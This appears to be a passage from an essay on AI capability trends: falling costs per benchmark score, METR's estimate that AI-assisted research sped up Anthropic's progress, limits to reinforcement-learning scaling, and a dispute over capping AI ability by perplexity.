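Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. On one PhD-level science test, the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. Price cuts and better chips can't plausibly explain all of that, so newer models must reach the score with far less computation, through fewer active parameters, shorter answers or both. Such a large reduction would be hard to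 achieve if the ability appeared only at a fixed size.

AI's own contribution to research is another source of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

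Some of these sources may run out. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that horizons will grow more slowly once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If that share rises from 1 to 50 per cent, the computing power used for reinforcement learning grows 50-fold on top of the growth in total computing power, and that increase can't be repeated.

Size could also matter without a phase shift. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that some better algorithms help only in larger training runs. Progress would then slow if computing power stopped growing, even if networks changed gradually as they grew.

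Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, better data and AI-assisted research can account for rapid progress without a reorganisation of the network at some critical size. Such a reorganisation hasn't been ruled out, since few people have looked inside the newest models while varying only their size. But there are much better reasons to expect general intelligence soon than a count of phase shifts, so doubting the phase shifts is not in itself a reason to expect it late.

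### The dispute over perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text and which Pachocki had recommended eight days earlier. He thinks the many techniques for building AI products mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a good text predictor. If so, perplexity measures the most important part of an AI system's ability.

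Some evidence supports basing a limit on loss. Du and colleagues found that models of the same design with the same loss had similar abilities, whatever their size. But the models they tested hadn't been through the kind of reinforcement learning that produced o3. Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He said that it misses much of what makes current models capable, that developers could game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Lorica adds another objection from Anthropic, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models.

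Ivanov gives an extreme example of a model whose loss doesn't reflect its ability. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable. If his results for open models hold more widely, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. He thinks that slowdown might still be worthwhile.

A loss figure also doesn't show which abilities to expect. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of caution about AI, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A limit also has to stop the right models, and one set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.
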